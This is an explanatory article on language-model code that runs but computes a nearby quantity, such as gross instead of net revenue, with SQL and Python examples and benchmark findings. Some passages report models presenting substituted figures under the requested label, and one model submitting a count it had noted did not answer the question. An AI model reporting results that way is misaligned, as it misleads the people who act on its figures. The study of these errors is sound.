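# When generated code answers a nearby question: substituted quantities in the output of language models

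## What does it mean for code to answer a nearby question?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer code from a request in ordinary language. Some of that code runs and returns a believable number, but computes a quantity related to the one the user wanted instead of that quantity itself. This kind of error, a *substitution*, is hard to notice. Most of the research on it comes from text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a query in the database language SQL.

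Take a shop that keeps its sales in a table called `orders`:

| Order | Region | gross_amount | discount | refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 300 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | North | 250 | 0 | 130 |
| 3 | South | 450 | 40 | 0 |

Gross revenue is the total of sales before anything comes off. Net revenue is what remains once the shop subtracts discounts and refunds. A manager asks for net revenue, and the model writes:

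```sql
SELECT SUM(gross_amount) AS net_revenue FROM orders
```

The database returns 1,000 under the heading `net_revenue`. The right answer is 800, because the shop gave 70 in discounts and refunded 130. The correct query would sum `gross_amount - discount - refund`.

The gross total of 1,000 looks plausible to someone who does not already know the answer. Besides making the total too high, the error can change which region ranks first. North leads South by 550 to 450 in gross revenue, but South leads by 410 to 390 in net revenue because the one large refund was in the North. A manager who relied on the gross figures to put more money into the stronger region would choose North by mistake.

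### Models, queries and scores

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2024) describes the usual stages of training. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, then practises on instructions paired with good responses, and is then adjusted towards the outputs that people prefer. It produces SQL the same way it produces prose, and the process doesn't include running the query or checking the result unless a developer adds a step for that.

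A query is an instruction to a database, such as to add up a column or keep only certain rows. To write one, the model needs the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns, with their types and links. The shop's schema is a single table with five columns. The schema is often not enough. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a column in which the value 2 means a completed sale, which nobody could guess from the column's name.

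Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to measure how well models do this. Two widely used ones are Spider and BIRD, each with more than 10,000 questions over many databases. Each question comes with a reference query that the benchmark's creators regard as correct. The usual score is execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the reference query on the test database.

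As Alrashed and colleagues explain, two queries mean the same thing only if they return the same result on every valid database, and no general procedure can decide that. Execution accuracy is a compromise that compares their results on one test database. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2026), in *SpotIt*, call the resulting scores optimistic, because two different queries can return the same result on the test data by coincidence.

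This happens easily with substitutions, as the shop example shows. Suppose a benchmark question is which region had the higher net revenue, and the refund on order 2 was 100 instead of 130. North would then lead on net revenue too, by 420 to 410. The gross and net queries would both return "North", so the substitution would count as correct under execution accuracy.

*ESQ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business databases, calls this kind of pass "silent divergence". Its main test reruns the passing query on a second database, built so that a stated condition on the result makes a difference. In the shop's case, a second database with the larger refund would work. The benchmark also counts a pass as divergent when the result matches that of a prepared distractor query. This test is cruder, because a correct net query also matches the distractor if the gross and net queries agree on the original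 data.

Execution accuracy can also mark a correct query as wrong. Alrashed and colleagues point out that this happens when the reference query is itself incorrect.

### Why only some errors are silent

If the model leaves out the closing bracket after `gross_amount`, the database cannot parse the query and rejects it with a syntax error. If the query is grammatical but contains an operation the database cannot carry out, such as dividing by a refund of zero on a system that forbids it, the database stops partway and reports a runtime error. In both cases the user gets an error message instead of a number.

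A semantic error, such as the gross query, is code that is valid in its language but does not do what the request means. *TAHOE* (2026), which describes a system for improving generated SQL, notes that the database engine can detect an invalid query by itself, but a semantic error is found only when someone compares the result with a known correct answer or checks it.

This is because the manager's request never reaches the database. The engine checks the query against SQL's grammar and the schema, then does the arithmetic. The gross query passes these checks, and its arithmetic is correct. The heading `net_revenue` is only a label the model gave the results column, and `SUM(gross_amount)` would return the same 1,000 under any other heading. But a human reader may well take the label as evidence that the figure is net revenue. The software developer Simon Willison warns on his blog that code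 from language models usually looks excellent, with good names and convincing comments, and that this can lull people into a false sense of security.

The result of a query sometimes reveals a semantic error. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), which describes a system for Oracle databases, distinguishes queries that fail, queries that run but return no rows, and queries that return rows. An empty result often means that a filter is too strict, though sometimes it is correct. The form of a result can also reveal an error. *FALCON* (2026), which presents a method for generating text-to-SQL training data, analyses 100 wrong queries and has a category for those that answer "a related but distinct question". In its example, the user asks how many orders there were last month and the model returns a list of all the orders, an error most people would notice.

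A substitution is much harder to notice when one amount replaces another. Gross and net revenue, for example, are both single numbers in the same currency, and in many businesses they are similar in size. In *GROUND*, a study of business reporting, Pillai (2026), an engineer at the car-services company Cox Automotive, ranks such a substitution as worse than an execution error because the answer looks authoritative. Somebody has to fix a query that visibly fails, but the person reading the report at least knows to wait.

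### Clear requests, open requests and missing data

The manager clearly asked for a specific quantity, and the table held everything needed to compute it, so the good response is 800, without a clarifying question or a list of alternatives. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, count it as a false alarm when a model raises a choice that the wording has already settled. *TrustSQL* (2024), an earlier benchmark of reliability, treats declining an answerable question as neutral because it neither helps nor misleads anyone.

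How clear the request is depends on whether the definition is available. A company that books refunds as a separate expense would subtract only the discounts and get 930. If that practice isn't documented anywhere the model can see, 800 is a reasonable guess but still the wrong figure. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) similarly holds that a failure is not necessarily the system's fault when the input lacks information that goes beyond common sense.

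If the manager had asked only for "revenue", the request would be underspecified, because it fits gross revenue and net revenue equally well. Neither 1,000 nor 800 would be wrong. Xu and colleagues call it a "silent choice" when the model settles such a question without telling the user. Their example is a request for the average rental price per day of a set of films. Suppose two films each cost \$6, one for two days and the other for six. Averaging the daily prices gives (\$3 + \$1)/2, or \$2.00. Dividing the average price by the average rental period gives \$6/4, or \$1.50. Xu and colleagues gave the underspecified request to four current models, and all four returned the average of the daily prices. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, mentioned that there was a choice, and only Sonnet also supplied the other calculation.

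People also make choices like this without stating them. Xu and colleagues describe an influential study that reported that high public debt slows economic growth. The study averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as one with many. With corrected data and every year counted equally, average growth in the high-debt group was 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%. Some of that difference comes from the data corrections rather than the averaging, but the example shows that a choice of this kind can go unnoticed in a published finding.

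Researchers disagree about what a model should do with an open request. Xu and colleagues want it to name the choice and return both results. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) count ambiguity as a flaw in *PremiseSQL*, their benchmark of flawed questions, and want the model to point it out instead of writing SQL. Pillai would have the system ask for clarification. Commercial products also differ. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's assistant rejects questions that its classifier marks as ambiguous, while the Databricks assistant asks the user if it has been instructed to. For the shop, "1,000 gross, 800 net" seems clearly better than a refusal, since the manager only has to read one extra line. If the request had a dozen possible readings, a clarifying question would be easier on the manager than a list of results.

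If the manager meant net revenue and received 1,000, the harm is the same as in the original example. Yet a reviewer who had only the request and the code could not say the code was wrong. This makes errors hard to count. A benchmark with one reference query per question will mark one reading as correct and the other as a mistake, so its score on ambiguous questions partly measures whether the model guessed which reading the benchmark's creators prefer.

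In the remaining case, the data cannot supply the answer. If the table no longer had the `discount` and `refund` columns and the model were asked for net revenue again, it might invent a column. Pillai gives an example of a query that refers to a `net_revenue` column in a table when neither the column nor the table exists. Such a query fails with an error. The model might instead use a stand-in, summing `gross_amount`, which does exist, and labeling the total net revenue. This mistake is more dangerous because the query runs without an error.

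Here the sources largely agree that the model should decline and give the reason. Lin and colleagues' requirement is strict: the model should withhold SQL if and only if the question has a flaw, and its explanation must identify a real flaw, so a blanket refusal earns no credit. They also describe the opposite habit, in which a model repairs a bad question with an unsupported assumption. For example, a user asks about the "person with id 5" in a database that has no table of persons, and the model assumes, without saying so, that the user meant an actor. Pillai allows the system to offer an approved alternative, and that seems right for the shop as well. "The table has no discounts or refunds, but gross revenue was 1,000" is a useful answer. The stand-in becomes a substitution when the model presents it as the quantity the manager requested.

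### The dispute over "hallucination"

Many researchers would call some or all of these errors hallucinations. The word came into computing as a name for fluent text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Huang and colleagues divide it into factuality hallucination, which is output that conflicts with the real world or is unverifiable, and faithfulness hallucination, which is output that departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context or its own logic. One of their examples of unfaithfulness is very close to a substitution. A user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?", and the model correctly answers that the capital is Paris instead of translating the question.

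The narrowest definition of hallucination in code comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*. They reason that generated code can conflict with a request either because the model failed to retain or recall some piece of information, or because it had the information but reasoned badly while turning it into code. They argue that only the first kind of failure should be called hallucination. Since nobody can tell from the finished code which kind occurred, they adopt a practical test, which counts as a hallucination any explicit conflict between the code and an established fact that a reader can see immediately, without working through complicated logic. The established facts include what the request states, the surrounding code and common knowledge such as mathematical laws.

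Liu and colleagues illustrate the test with a programming task about a number sequence whose second term, tri(1), is 3. One program sets that term to 1, which directly contradicts the task, so they count it as a hallucination. Another program has the right starting values but fails because it tries to use a later term before computing it. They call that a reasoning error. They also don't count syntax errors or "incomplete implementation", meaning code that meets only some of the requirements, as hallucinations.

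That last exclusion is hard to apply to the running example. If the manager's request defines net revenue as gross revenue less discounts and refunds, then returning the gross total looks like an explicit conflict with the request. It resembles a case that Liu and colleagues do count, a program that multiplies where the task asked for a sum. But a reader could equally call the gross query incomplete because it leaves out two subtractions. A query that subtracts the discounts but not the refunds, and so returns 930, is more clearly incomplete. The manager gets the wrong net revenue either way, and seems to have no reason to care about this boundary.

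Other papers define hallucination more broadly. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (2024) counts missing functionality as well as wrong functionality, so by that definition the 930 query is also a hallucination. *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) includes any plausible code that does not execute as expected or does not meet its requirements. It identifies cases by running the code on test inputs and comparing the output with the expected output. Its subcategory "logic deviation" covers code that runs without an error message but produces the wrong result. The survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) uses a still broader definition that covers syntax violations, crashes and poor code quality, and so includes the missing bracket.

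*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) focuses instead on elements that are fabricated, non-existent or unsupported by the context. The gross query doesn't fit this description well, because the column it sums is real. But the review's categories also include violations of functional requirements, which would cover the query.

Work on business analytics emphasizes the effect on the user. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, define hallucination as a wrong answer expressed confidently, and call it "silent hallucination" when the query runs but misleads. (Their employer, Cube, sells software that stores business definitions, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.) Alrashed and colleagues, who work at Google on checking model-written queries, use the term "deceptive failures" for valid SQL that executes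 but misses the user's intent, whatever went wrong inside the model.

The table applies these definitions to the gross query, with the manager wanting net revenue each time.

| Definition | Clear request, data available | Request says only "revenue" | Discounts and refunds not in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: explicit conflict with an established fact | Yes, unless one reads it as incomplete | No; the code contradicts nothing stated | Probably; the request said net |
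| Tian and colleagues: fails to run as expected or to meet requirements | Yes | Depends on which total the tester expected | Yes, though no correct total exists to test against |
| *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*: fabricated or unsupported elements | Doubtful on the wording, yes on the categories | No | Yes, if treating gross as net is an unsupported element |
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev: confident wrong answer | Yes | Yes, judged by what the manager meant | Yes |
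| Alrashed and colleagues: valid SQL that misses the intent | Yes | Yes, judged by what the manager meant | Yes |

The definitions differ most when a request is underspecified. Liu and colleagues compare the code with what the request states, while the analytics paper compares the result with what the user had in mind. The second comparison matters more to someone about to act on the number, but it is much harder to make, because a researcher working from old questions usually cannot ask what each person meant.

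The broad definitions also cover errors that are not substitutions. Queries that filter on the wrong month or count every customer twice are deceptive failures too, so the rate of deceptive failures is a poor measure of how common substitutions are. Finer categories do not always help, because they can separate similar substitutions. Rumiantsau and Fokeev report a common division, due to Qu and colleagues, between schema-based hallucinations, where the model picks the wrong table or column, and logic-based ones, where the columns are right but the calculation is wrong. In the shop's table, the gross query has a logic error because it leaves out the subtraction. If the table had contained a ready-made `net_amount` column, the same query would have had a schema error because the model chose the wrong column, but the manager would still have received 1,000. *FALCON* likewise has a category for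 related but distinct questions, but it separately classifies a query that returns bonuses when the user asked for salaries. Counting substitutions therefore requires reading the queries in several categories.

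## Which quantities get swapped, and what does the swap look like in code?

A substitution can change the column a query reads, the formula it applies, how it joins tables, how it averages, the date it uses, or the part of the business it covers. The shop's three orders can illustrate each of these. Unless otherwise noted, the manager wants net revenue and the right answer is 800.

### The wrong column and the incomplete formula

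The gross query, with its total of 1,000, reads the wrong column.

Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, found the same confusion in a test of 500 financial questions, each with a single figure as its answer. Both work at Daloopa, which supplied the database. Their most accurate setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, got 46 questions wrong. In nine of those it fetched a similar but incorrect series, such as "gross production" instead of "net production", or one component instead of the total. The model was looking up figures rather than writing code, but it also had to choose between similar names. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) lists confusion between similarly named columns in generated SQL among the errors that remained after the system had tried to correct its own queries.

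A query that uses the wrong source can produce nearly the right number. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes an agent (a model that works through a task in several steps, running queries as it goes) that had to compare first-quarter revenue with the year before. It used a plausible revenue table instead of the prescribed one, and its headline figures came within about 0.3% of the expected answer. The error may be larger in other periods. For example, the shop's gross and net revenue would be identical in a month without discounts or refunds, so a manager who checked the gross query that month would have no reason to distrust it later.

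An incomplete formula starts from the right columns and leaves one out:

```sql
SELECT SUM(gross_amount - discount) AS net_revenue
FROM orders                                   -- 930
```

This is probably harder to spot than the gross query, because a reviewer who knows that net revenue involves a subtraction will find one.

*FinDeepIndicator* (2026), a benchmark in which agents construct financial indicators, recorded the first error in each of 300 failed attempts. In 4.8% of them, that error was a partly wrong formula. Typically an accounting item was missing or was replaced by another, or the agent used a year-end balance where the definition required the average of the opening and closing balances. If a balance rises from 100 to 140 over the year, the average is 120, and dividing by 140 instead makes a ratio about 14% too low. In 87.7% of the failures, the first error was in the data,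 such as picking the wrong entry from a table. Some of these may also be substitutions, if the wrong entry was a related figure.

Two numbers can also be mismatched even when each is correct. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, mentions an output that compared a gross profit including other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. The difference between the two figures reflects both the company's performance and the difference in definitions.

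### An order ID in place of an order amount

The strangest documented case comes from Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI and read 900 transcripts of three models carrying out tasks with files and databases. One task asked how many orders "above" a certain number, such as 24734, came from customers in a given region. The orders table had a column for the order's ID and another for its amount. Some of the generated queries filtered on the ID:

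```sql
WHERE ORD_AMT > 24734    -- orders worth more than 24,734
WHERE ORD_ID  > 24734    -- orders numbered above 24,734
```

Llama 4 Maverick failed the simplest version of this task in two of 30 trials, both times for this reason. A harder version used CSV files (tables stored as plain text) and asked for the total value of the orders above the threshold. The ID filter appeared in 12 of the model's 28 failed trials on this version, though some of those also broke down into repetitive text. Roig saw the same mistake in Granite 4 Small, a much smaller model.

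Roig doubts that the instruction would confuse a person, and guesses that the cause is in the training data. Textbooks and tutorials rarely filter a money column by a number that isn't round, such as 24734, so the models may not recognize such a number as a sum of money. Giving the models the same questions with round and non-round thresholds would test this hypothesis. The wording may also have contributed, because "orders above 24734" has neither a currency sign nor the word "worth".

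The swap was probably easy to notice in Roig's database. The table had at most 1,000 orders with automatically assigned IDs, so if the numbering began at 1, no ID could exceed the threshold and the count would be zero. A zero did not prove an error, however, because it was the correct answer to some of the randomized tasks. In a business with six-digit order numbers, the same filter would return a large, believable count.

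In another of Roig's tasks, the models had to calculate the total revenue from one product category in one region. The column `ORDER_AMT` already held the revenue from each order, but DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three models, multiplied it by the product's base price in 10 of 30 trials. The column's name may partly explain the error. "Amount" can mean a number of units, and the table had no other column for quantity. If `ORDER_AMT` had counted units, multiplying it by the price would have been a sensible way to get revenue.

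### Joins that repeat or drop rows

Suppose the shop has a second table, `order_lines`, with one row for each product in an order. Order 2 has two lines and the other orders have one each. This time the manager asks for gross revenue, and the model joins the two tables:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.gross_amount) AS gross_revenue
FROM orders o
JOIN order_lines l ON l.order_id = o.order_id  -- 1,250
```

The join produces a row for every line, so the 250 from order 2 appears twice and the total is 1,250 instead of 1,000. The column and the formula are both correct. Counting rows after the same join would give four orders instead of three. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) has a separate category for queries that count the wrong object, and reports that models often include a count when one is needed but have difficulty selecting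 what to count.

In databases, a table's *grain* is what one row stands for, such as an order or a line of an order. Mistakes about grain may be common. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* examines 174 queries that ran without error but returned the wrong result, and estimates that 60–70% of them grouped the data by too few columns or aggregated at the wrong grain. The estimate is rough and doesn't show how many of those queries computed a recognizable quantity closely related to the requested one.

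A join can also remove rows. If the shop kept its refunds in a separate table, the model might write:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.gross_amount - o.discount - r.amount) AS net_revenue
FROM orders o
JOIN refunds r ON r.order_id = o.order_id      -- 120
```

An ordinary join keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables. Order 2 is the only order with a refund, so the query returns 120, the net revenue from refunded orders. Changing `JOIN` to `LEFT JOIN` keeps every order, but the total is still 120 because the refunds for orders 1 and 3 are `NULL`, subtracting `NULL` gives `NULL`, and `SUM` skips `NULL` values. To return 800, the query must also treat a missing refund as zero, with `COALESCE(r.amount, 0)`.

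*Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025) gives a real example in which a generated query joined a table of schools to a table of test scores and so dropped every school without scores.

Some bad joins produce a number unrelated to the quantity requested. In an example from *SQLens* (2025), a query matches client numbers to account numbers, although the database has no such link between the two tables. The query also has a faulty filter, so it returns nothing. With the filter corrected, it would return 23, a plausible count that includes clients and accounts matched only because they share a number.

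### Averages with different weights

The manager now asks what percentage of total sales the shop gave away in discounts. Two short queries look like candidates:

```sql
SELECT AVG(100.0 * discount / gross_amount) FROM orders       -- 6.3
SELECT 100.0 * SUM(discount) / SUM(gross_amount) FROM orders  -- 7.0
```

The discount rates on the three orders are 10%, 0% and 8.9%. The first query averages those rates, so every order counts equally. The second divides the 70 in discounts by the 1,000 in sales, so larger orders count for more. Only the second answers the manager's question. The first would be right if the manager had asked for the average discount rate per order.

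This is the same difference as in the film-rental and public-debt examples, except that the words "of total sales" make clear which calculation the manager wants. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, includes using the wrong unit of analysis, such as orders instead of dollars, among the statistical reasoning errors in its labelling instructions, along with computing a metric over the wrong population and using the wrong scale for a percentile.

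### The wrong date or the wrong event

Suppose the customers placed all three orders in March, the shop's first month, and the shop paid the refund in April. March's net revenue then depends on which date the query applies to the refund:

```sql
-- refund counted in the month of the order: 800
SELECT SUM(gross_amount - discount - refund) AS net_revenue
FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31'

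-- refund counted in the month of the refund: 930
SELECT SUM(gross_amount - discount
           - CASE WHEN refund_date <= '2026-03-31'
                  THEN refund ELSE 0 END) AS net_revenue
FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31'
```

With the second method, April starts at −130. Which figure is right depends on the shop's practice. Both methods give a total of 800 for the two months, so checking that total would not reveal a swap.

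Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues at the software vendor TextQL observed the same pattern on a larger scale in *Argo-Bench* (2026). They built a simulated food-delivery company with a database of 235 tables. Because they control the simulation, they know the true answer to each question. They tested 14 models at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 47 combinations, and ran each task once per combination.

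One task asked for a dashboard of how long the company withheld money it owed to restaurants, measured in dollar-days (a dollar withheld for ten days counts as ten). Claude Opus 5.5 used the date each payment cleared the bank, while the accepted answer used the payment date. Its total was 206.1 million dollar-days instead of 192.1 million, which is 7.3% too high. Every year-end total was still correct, as in the shop. Only nine of the 47 runs passed this task.

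Dates were also the largest source of error for Kim and Huang, accounting for 29 of the 46 wrong answers from their best setup. When one question asked for revenue in the fiscal year that ended in March 2023, the model requested the period labelled 2023. The database names fiscal years after the year they start in, so the model received the figure for the following year. Another common error came on a question about the low end of the revenue forecast that the software company Domo announced in March 2021. The correct answer was \$56.5 million, but agents returned \$60 million, from a later announcement about the same quarter. Kim and Huang attribute most of these errors to undocumented conventions in the database, since the models had understood the questions.

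Related events can be as easy to confuse as related dates. Tomitsuka and colleagues asked how many location reports the couriers' app had sent. The app sends one every half hour while a courier is waiting for work, but the database keeps only the hourly ones. For January, 29 of the 47 runs returned exactly the number of reports kept, 13,575,751, instead of the 14,541,453 sent, an undercount of about 7%. Only one run corrected for this successfully.

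Their question about orders turned away because kitchens were full is less clear-cut. The expected answer counted orders that the platform itself had refused, 5,811 in January. Opus 5.5 found the code for those refusals but deliberately ignored it and used the reasons restaurants enter when they reject an order themselves. None of the 47 runs passed. When the researchers added a sentence saying which event they meant, 18 of 47 passed, and they accept that the original wording was partly at fault. Many of the original failures were therefore answers to an underspecified request.

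### The wrong scope

If the orders table recorded where each sale took place, the model could compute net revenue correctly for only part of the shop. Say orders 1 and 3 came in online and order 2 at the counter:

```sql
SELECT SUM(gross_amount - discount - refund) AS net_revenue
FROM orders
WHERE channel = 'online'                      -- 680
```

Here a careful reader can at least see the filter. If the shop kept its online sales in a separate table called `sales`, a query on that table would return the same 680 and contain no filter.

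Tomitsuka and colleagues describe a subtler change of scope in a marketing dashboard for a simulated company. The dashboard had to compare how members and non-members responded to discount offers. A member whose card is declined keeps the benefits for seven days, but the membership contract stays open for about two weeks after that. In 24 runs the model used the contract dates to identify members, so its member group included people who had already lost their benefits.

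The more careful of these runs overcounted messages to members by 7,664, against a true figure of 861,125. The error was less than 1% overall, but it wasn't spread evenly. Some of the dashboard's groups contained only a few hundred messages, and the count for one group was off by 27%. For one of the 31 offers, the error reversed the comparison between customers who received the discount and those who got the same message without it. Seven of the 24 runs had every other figure right to within a few dollars.

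### The same fault outside databases

A *subsequence* of a string keeps some of its letters in their original order and may skip others. A *substring* is an unbroken stretch. The longest common subsequence of `ABCBDAB` and `BDCABA` has four letters, for example `BCBA`, while their longest common substring has only two, for example `AB`. Suppose a user asks for the length of the longest common subsequence and receives this Python function:

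```python
def longest_common_subsequence(a, b):
    best = 0
    length = [[0] * (len(b) + 1) for _ in range(len(a) + 1)]
    for i in range(1, len(a) + 1):
        for j in range(1, len(b) + 1):
            if a[i - 1] == b[j - 1]:
                length[i][j] = length[i - 1][j - 1] + 1
                best = max(best, length[i][j])
    return best
```

The function returns 2. It compares every letter of one string with every letter of the other and extends a match by one whenever two letters agree. When they differ, the entry in the grid stays at zero and the match has to start again, so the function finds only unbroken stretches. Two more lines after the `if` block would make it correct:

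```python
            else:
                length[i][j] = max(length[i - 1][j], length[i][j - 1])
```

They carry the best length so far past letters that don't match, and the function then returns 4.

A test with `ABCD` and `BCDE` would not distinguish the two versions. The longest common subsequence, `BCD`, is unbroken in each string, so both versions return 3. The faulty function also returns the correct answer for any other pair of strings with that property, and for any pair with no letters in common.

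In an optimization program, the swapped quantity can be the goal. Tomitsuka and colleagues asked models where the delivery company should cut \$9.6 million from its courier bonuses. The company pays these bonuses to avoid surge pay, the higher rates it owes couriers at busy times. GPT-6 Astra planned to cut the bonuses that bought the fewest hours of courier work. In the simulation, this plan lost \$86,281, while cutting every bonus by the same share would have saved about \$402,000. Opus 5.5 cut the bonuses that did least to reduce surge pay and saved \$3.09 million. The prompt didn't explain what the bonuses were for, so both models had to work out the goal from the data.

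### How names and comments hide the swap

The function name `longest_common_subsequence` is as misleading as the heading `net_revenue` on the shop's gross query. A Python version of that query can repeat the label several times:

```python
# Net revenue: sales after discounts and refunds
net_revenue = orders["gross_amount"].sum()
print(f"Net revenue: {net_revenue:,}")
```

This prints "Net revenue: 1,000", and the comment gives the correct definition. A reviewer who compares the code with the request finds the right words in all three lines and may never look closely at the calculation in the second. Without the comment, and with the variable renamed `x`, that line would read `x = orders["gross_amount"].sum()`, and the reviewer would have to work out what `x` was.

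Some experimental evidence supports this. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes a study in which Avidan and Feitelson showed people functions either as originally written or with the variables renamed `a`, `b`, `c` and so on. They concluded that the original names were so misleading that they were worse than meaningless letters, though the programmers presumably hadn't meant to mislead anyone. The study concerned variables inside functions, so applying it to the heading of a results column is a modest inference.

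A model that reviews the code may have the same trouble. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tested models on code with deliberately confusing names and found that the names affected their understanding of the code. This stress test does not estimate how often the problem occurs in real projects.

The text that accompanies an answer can also reveal a swap. In the task about withheld payments, Opus 5.5 wrote that it had ignored the payment dates. In the task about location reports, Astra wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. These notes would warn someone who read them alongside the figures, but not a manager who saw only the finished dashboard.

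## Why does a model write code for a related quantity?

A model could write `SELECT SUM(gross_amount) AS net_revenue FROM orders` for several reasons. The schema may not have included the shop's definition of net revenue. The model may also have matched "revenue" to the most similar column name, or produced a plain total because that is a very common sales query. The query returns 1,000 whatever the reason, so researchers have to change one thing at a time and see whether the error goes away.

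*LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* names four possible causes of wrong code: poor training data, weak understanding of the user's intention, missing knowledge, and too little awareness of the rest of the project. These causes are broad enough to fit almost any error. More specific mechanisms are easier to test, although most tests of them use general programming tasks and don't count substitutions separately.

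### The definition is missing

The shop's schema doesn't record whether refunds reduce revenue or count as a separate expense, so the model uses whichever treatment is usual in its training text. If the shop's practice differs, even a much more capable model could not work out the right figure from the schema.

Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, tested whether models do better with more background. From one entity-relationship diagram, which shows the things a database describes (such as customers, products and orders) and how they are related, they built several databases that held the same data in different arrangements of tables. They then asked four models the same 15 questions about every version. A model that interprets the data correctly should give the same answer to a given question on every version.

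When the researchers gave the models only the schema for their retail data, Gemini's answers matched in 88.7% of the comparisons between versions, Claude's in 82.2%, GPT-5.4's in 69.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's in 47.4%, an average disagreement of about 28%. When they added the diagram and a written description of how they had arranged the tables, disagreement fell to about 10%. They conclude that many of the earlier errors came from missing information about what the relationships in the data represented.

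This supports the idea that models lack background, but it doesn't fully address the shop's problem. The added text described the tables and their relationships, not how a company calculates its figures. Retail questions that used a term needing a definition, such as a customer's "total spend", included the definition. Kanchinadam and colleagues also had no reference answers, so they measured consistency rather than correctness. A model that summed gross sales in every version would have been perfectly consistent. Experiments with semantic layers, which contain written business definitions, test this cause more directly.

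The values in a column can be as obscure as its name. The prompts in this experiment contained no data, and some queries looked for the type "clip" where the database stored "Clip". Such a filter matches no rows, so the query returns zeros or an empty result.

### Names that match the request

A text-to-SQL system first has to connect the words of the request to tables and columns, a step that researchers call schema linking. A matching name is usually good evidence, because programmers tend to name things after what they contain, but it misleads when the closest name belongs to a related quantity. If the shop's first column were named `revenue` instead of `gross_amount`, a request for net revenue would match it more closely, even though the column would still hold gross sales.

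Kanchinadam and colleagues suggest that models rely heavily on such matches, and some of their examples are consistent with this. Their second dataset describes a social-media site, and they arranged the data in ten ways. Some of the site's creators are also streamers, who broadcast live. One question asked how many times people had viewed each creator's content. In one arrangement, which had a table of creators, the generated query returned 2,843 rows. In another, the creators were in a general table of accounts, while the streamers still had their own table. The query for that arrangement used the streamers' table and returned only 1,480 rows. It ran without an error but left out every creator who wasn't a streamer.

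That is a substitution of scope. It may have happened because the `creator_accounts` table was missing, which left `streamers` as the most specific name available, or the model may have been confused about which accounts were creators. The experiment can't separate these explanations because each new arrangement changed the tables' structure as well as their names.

Some other mismatches clearly came from the database structure. Claude was asked how many clips came from each live stream. For one version of the database, it wrote a query that counted rows in a table listing only the streams with clips. For another, it started from all the streams and included those with zero clips. In a third, live streams shared a table with other live content, and the query didn't filter out the other content, which added about 2,000 records. Gemini made a similar mistake when it looked for the streamers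 with the most live streams. Its query put an empty ID at the top of the list, with 2,000 streams.

On the social-media data, the answers matched in 81.6% of comparisons for Gemini, 67.8% for Claude, 43.6% for ChatGPT and 33.9% for DeepSeek. These figures probably overstate the effect of how the tables are arranged. The researchers generated only one query per question and version, so they could not measure how much a model's answers vary when nothing changes. One of their examples suggests that they do vary. They asked which subscribers follow creators who own more than one channel, and the relevant tables had the same structure in two versions. DeepSeek answered correctly for one version. For the other, it returned subscribers whose creators had more than one channel between them, which would include someone following two creators with one channel each.

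The wording of the questions also contributed. "How many clips were derived from each live stream?" doesn't specify whether to list streams with no clips. The retail questions were more explicit and produced more agreement. But the researchers had also switched to newer models by then, so either change could be responsible.

One example from general programming shows that a model can be sensitive to how a function's name is written. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reproduces the example from Wang and colleagues (2022). The function is called `removeLowercase` in one version of a task and `remove_lowercase` in the other. The model solves only one version, even though the names mean the same thing and the description is identical. The example doesn't show that a name with the wrong meaning will lead a model to the wrong quantity.

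### The familiar version of a task

A model's training text contains many solutions to popular problems and far fewer to unusual variations on them. If a request differs from a popular problem by one word, most of it still matches that problem, so the model may write the popular solution. This could explain why a model asked for the longest common subsequence might return code for the longest common substring, or the reverse, depending on which appeared more often in its training text with similar wording.

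In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) ran an early test of this. They used GPT-4 to alter 100 problems from HumanEval, a well-known set of short Python tasks, and checked the results by hand. One problem originally asks for the number of vowels in a string, and the altered version asks for only the lowercase vowels. A program that still counts every vowel would pass any test without capital letters. Across 51 models, the average score was 24.0% lower on the altered problems than on the originals, although the difficulty was roughly the same.

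Scores fell more for models with extra training in following instructions than for models without it. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that some models had memorized the benchmark. But the scores show only that a program failed, and nobody counted how many of the failed programs solved the original problem instead.

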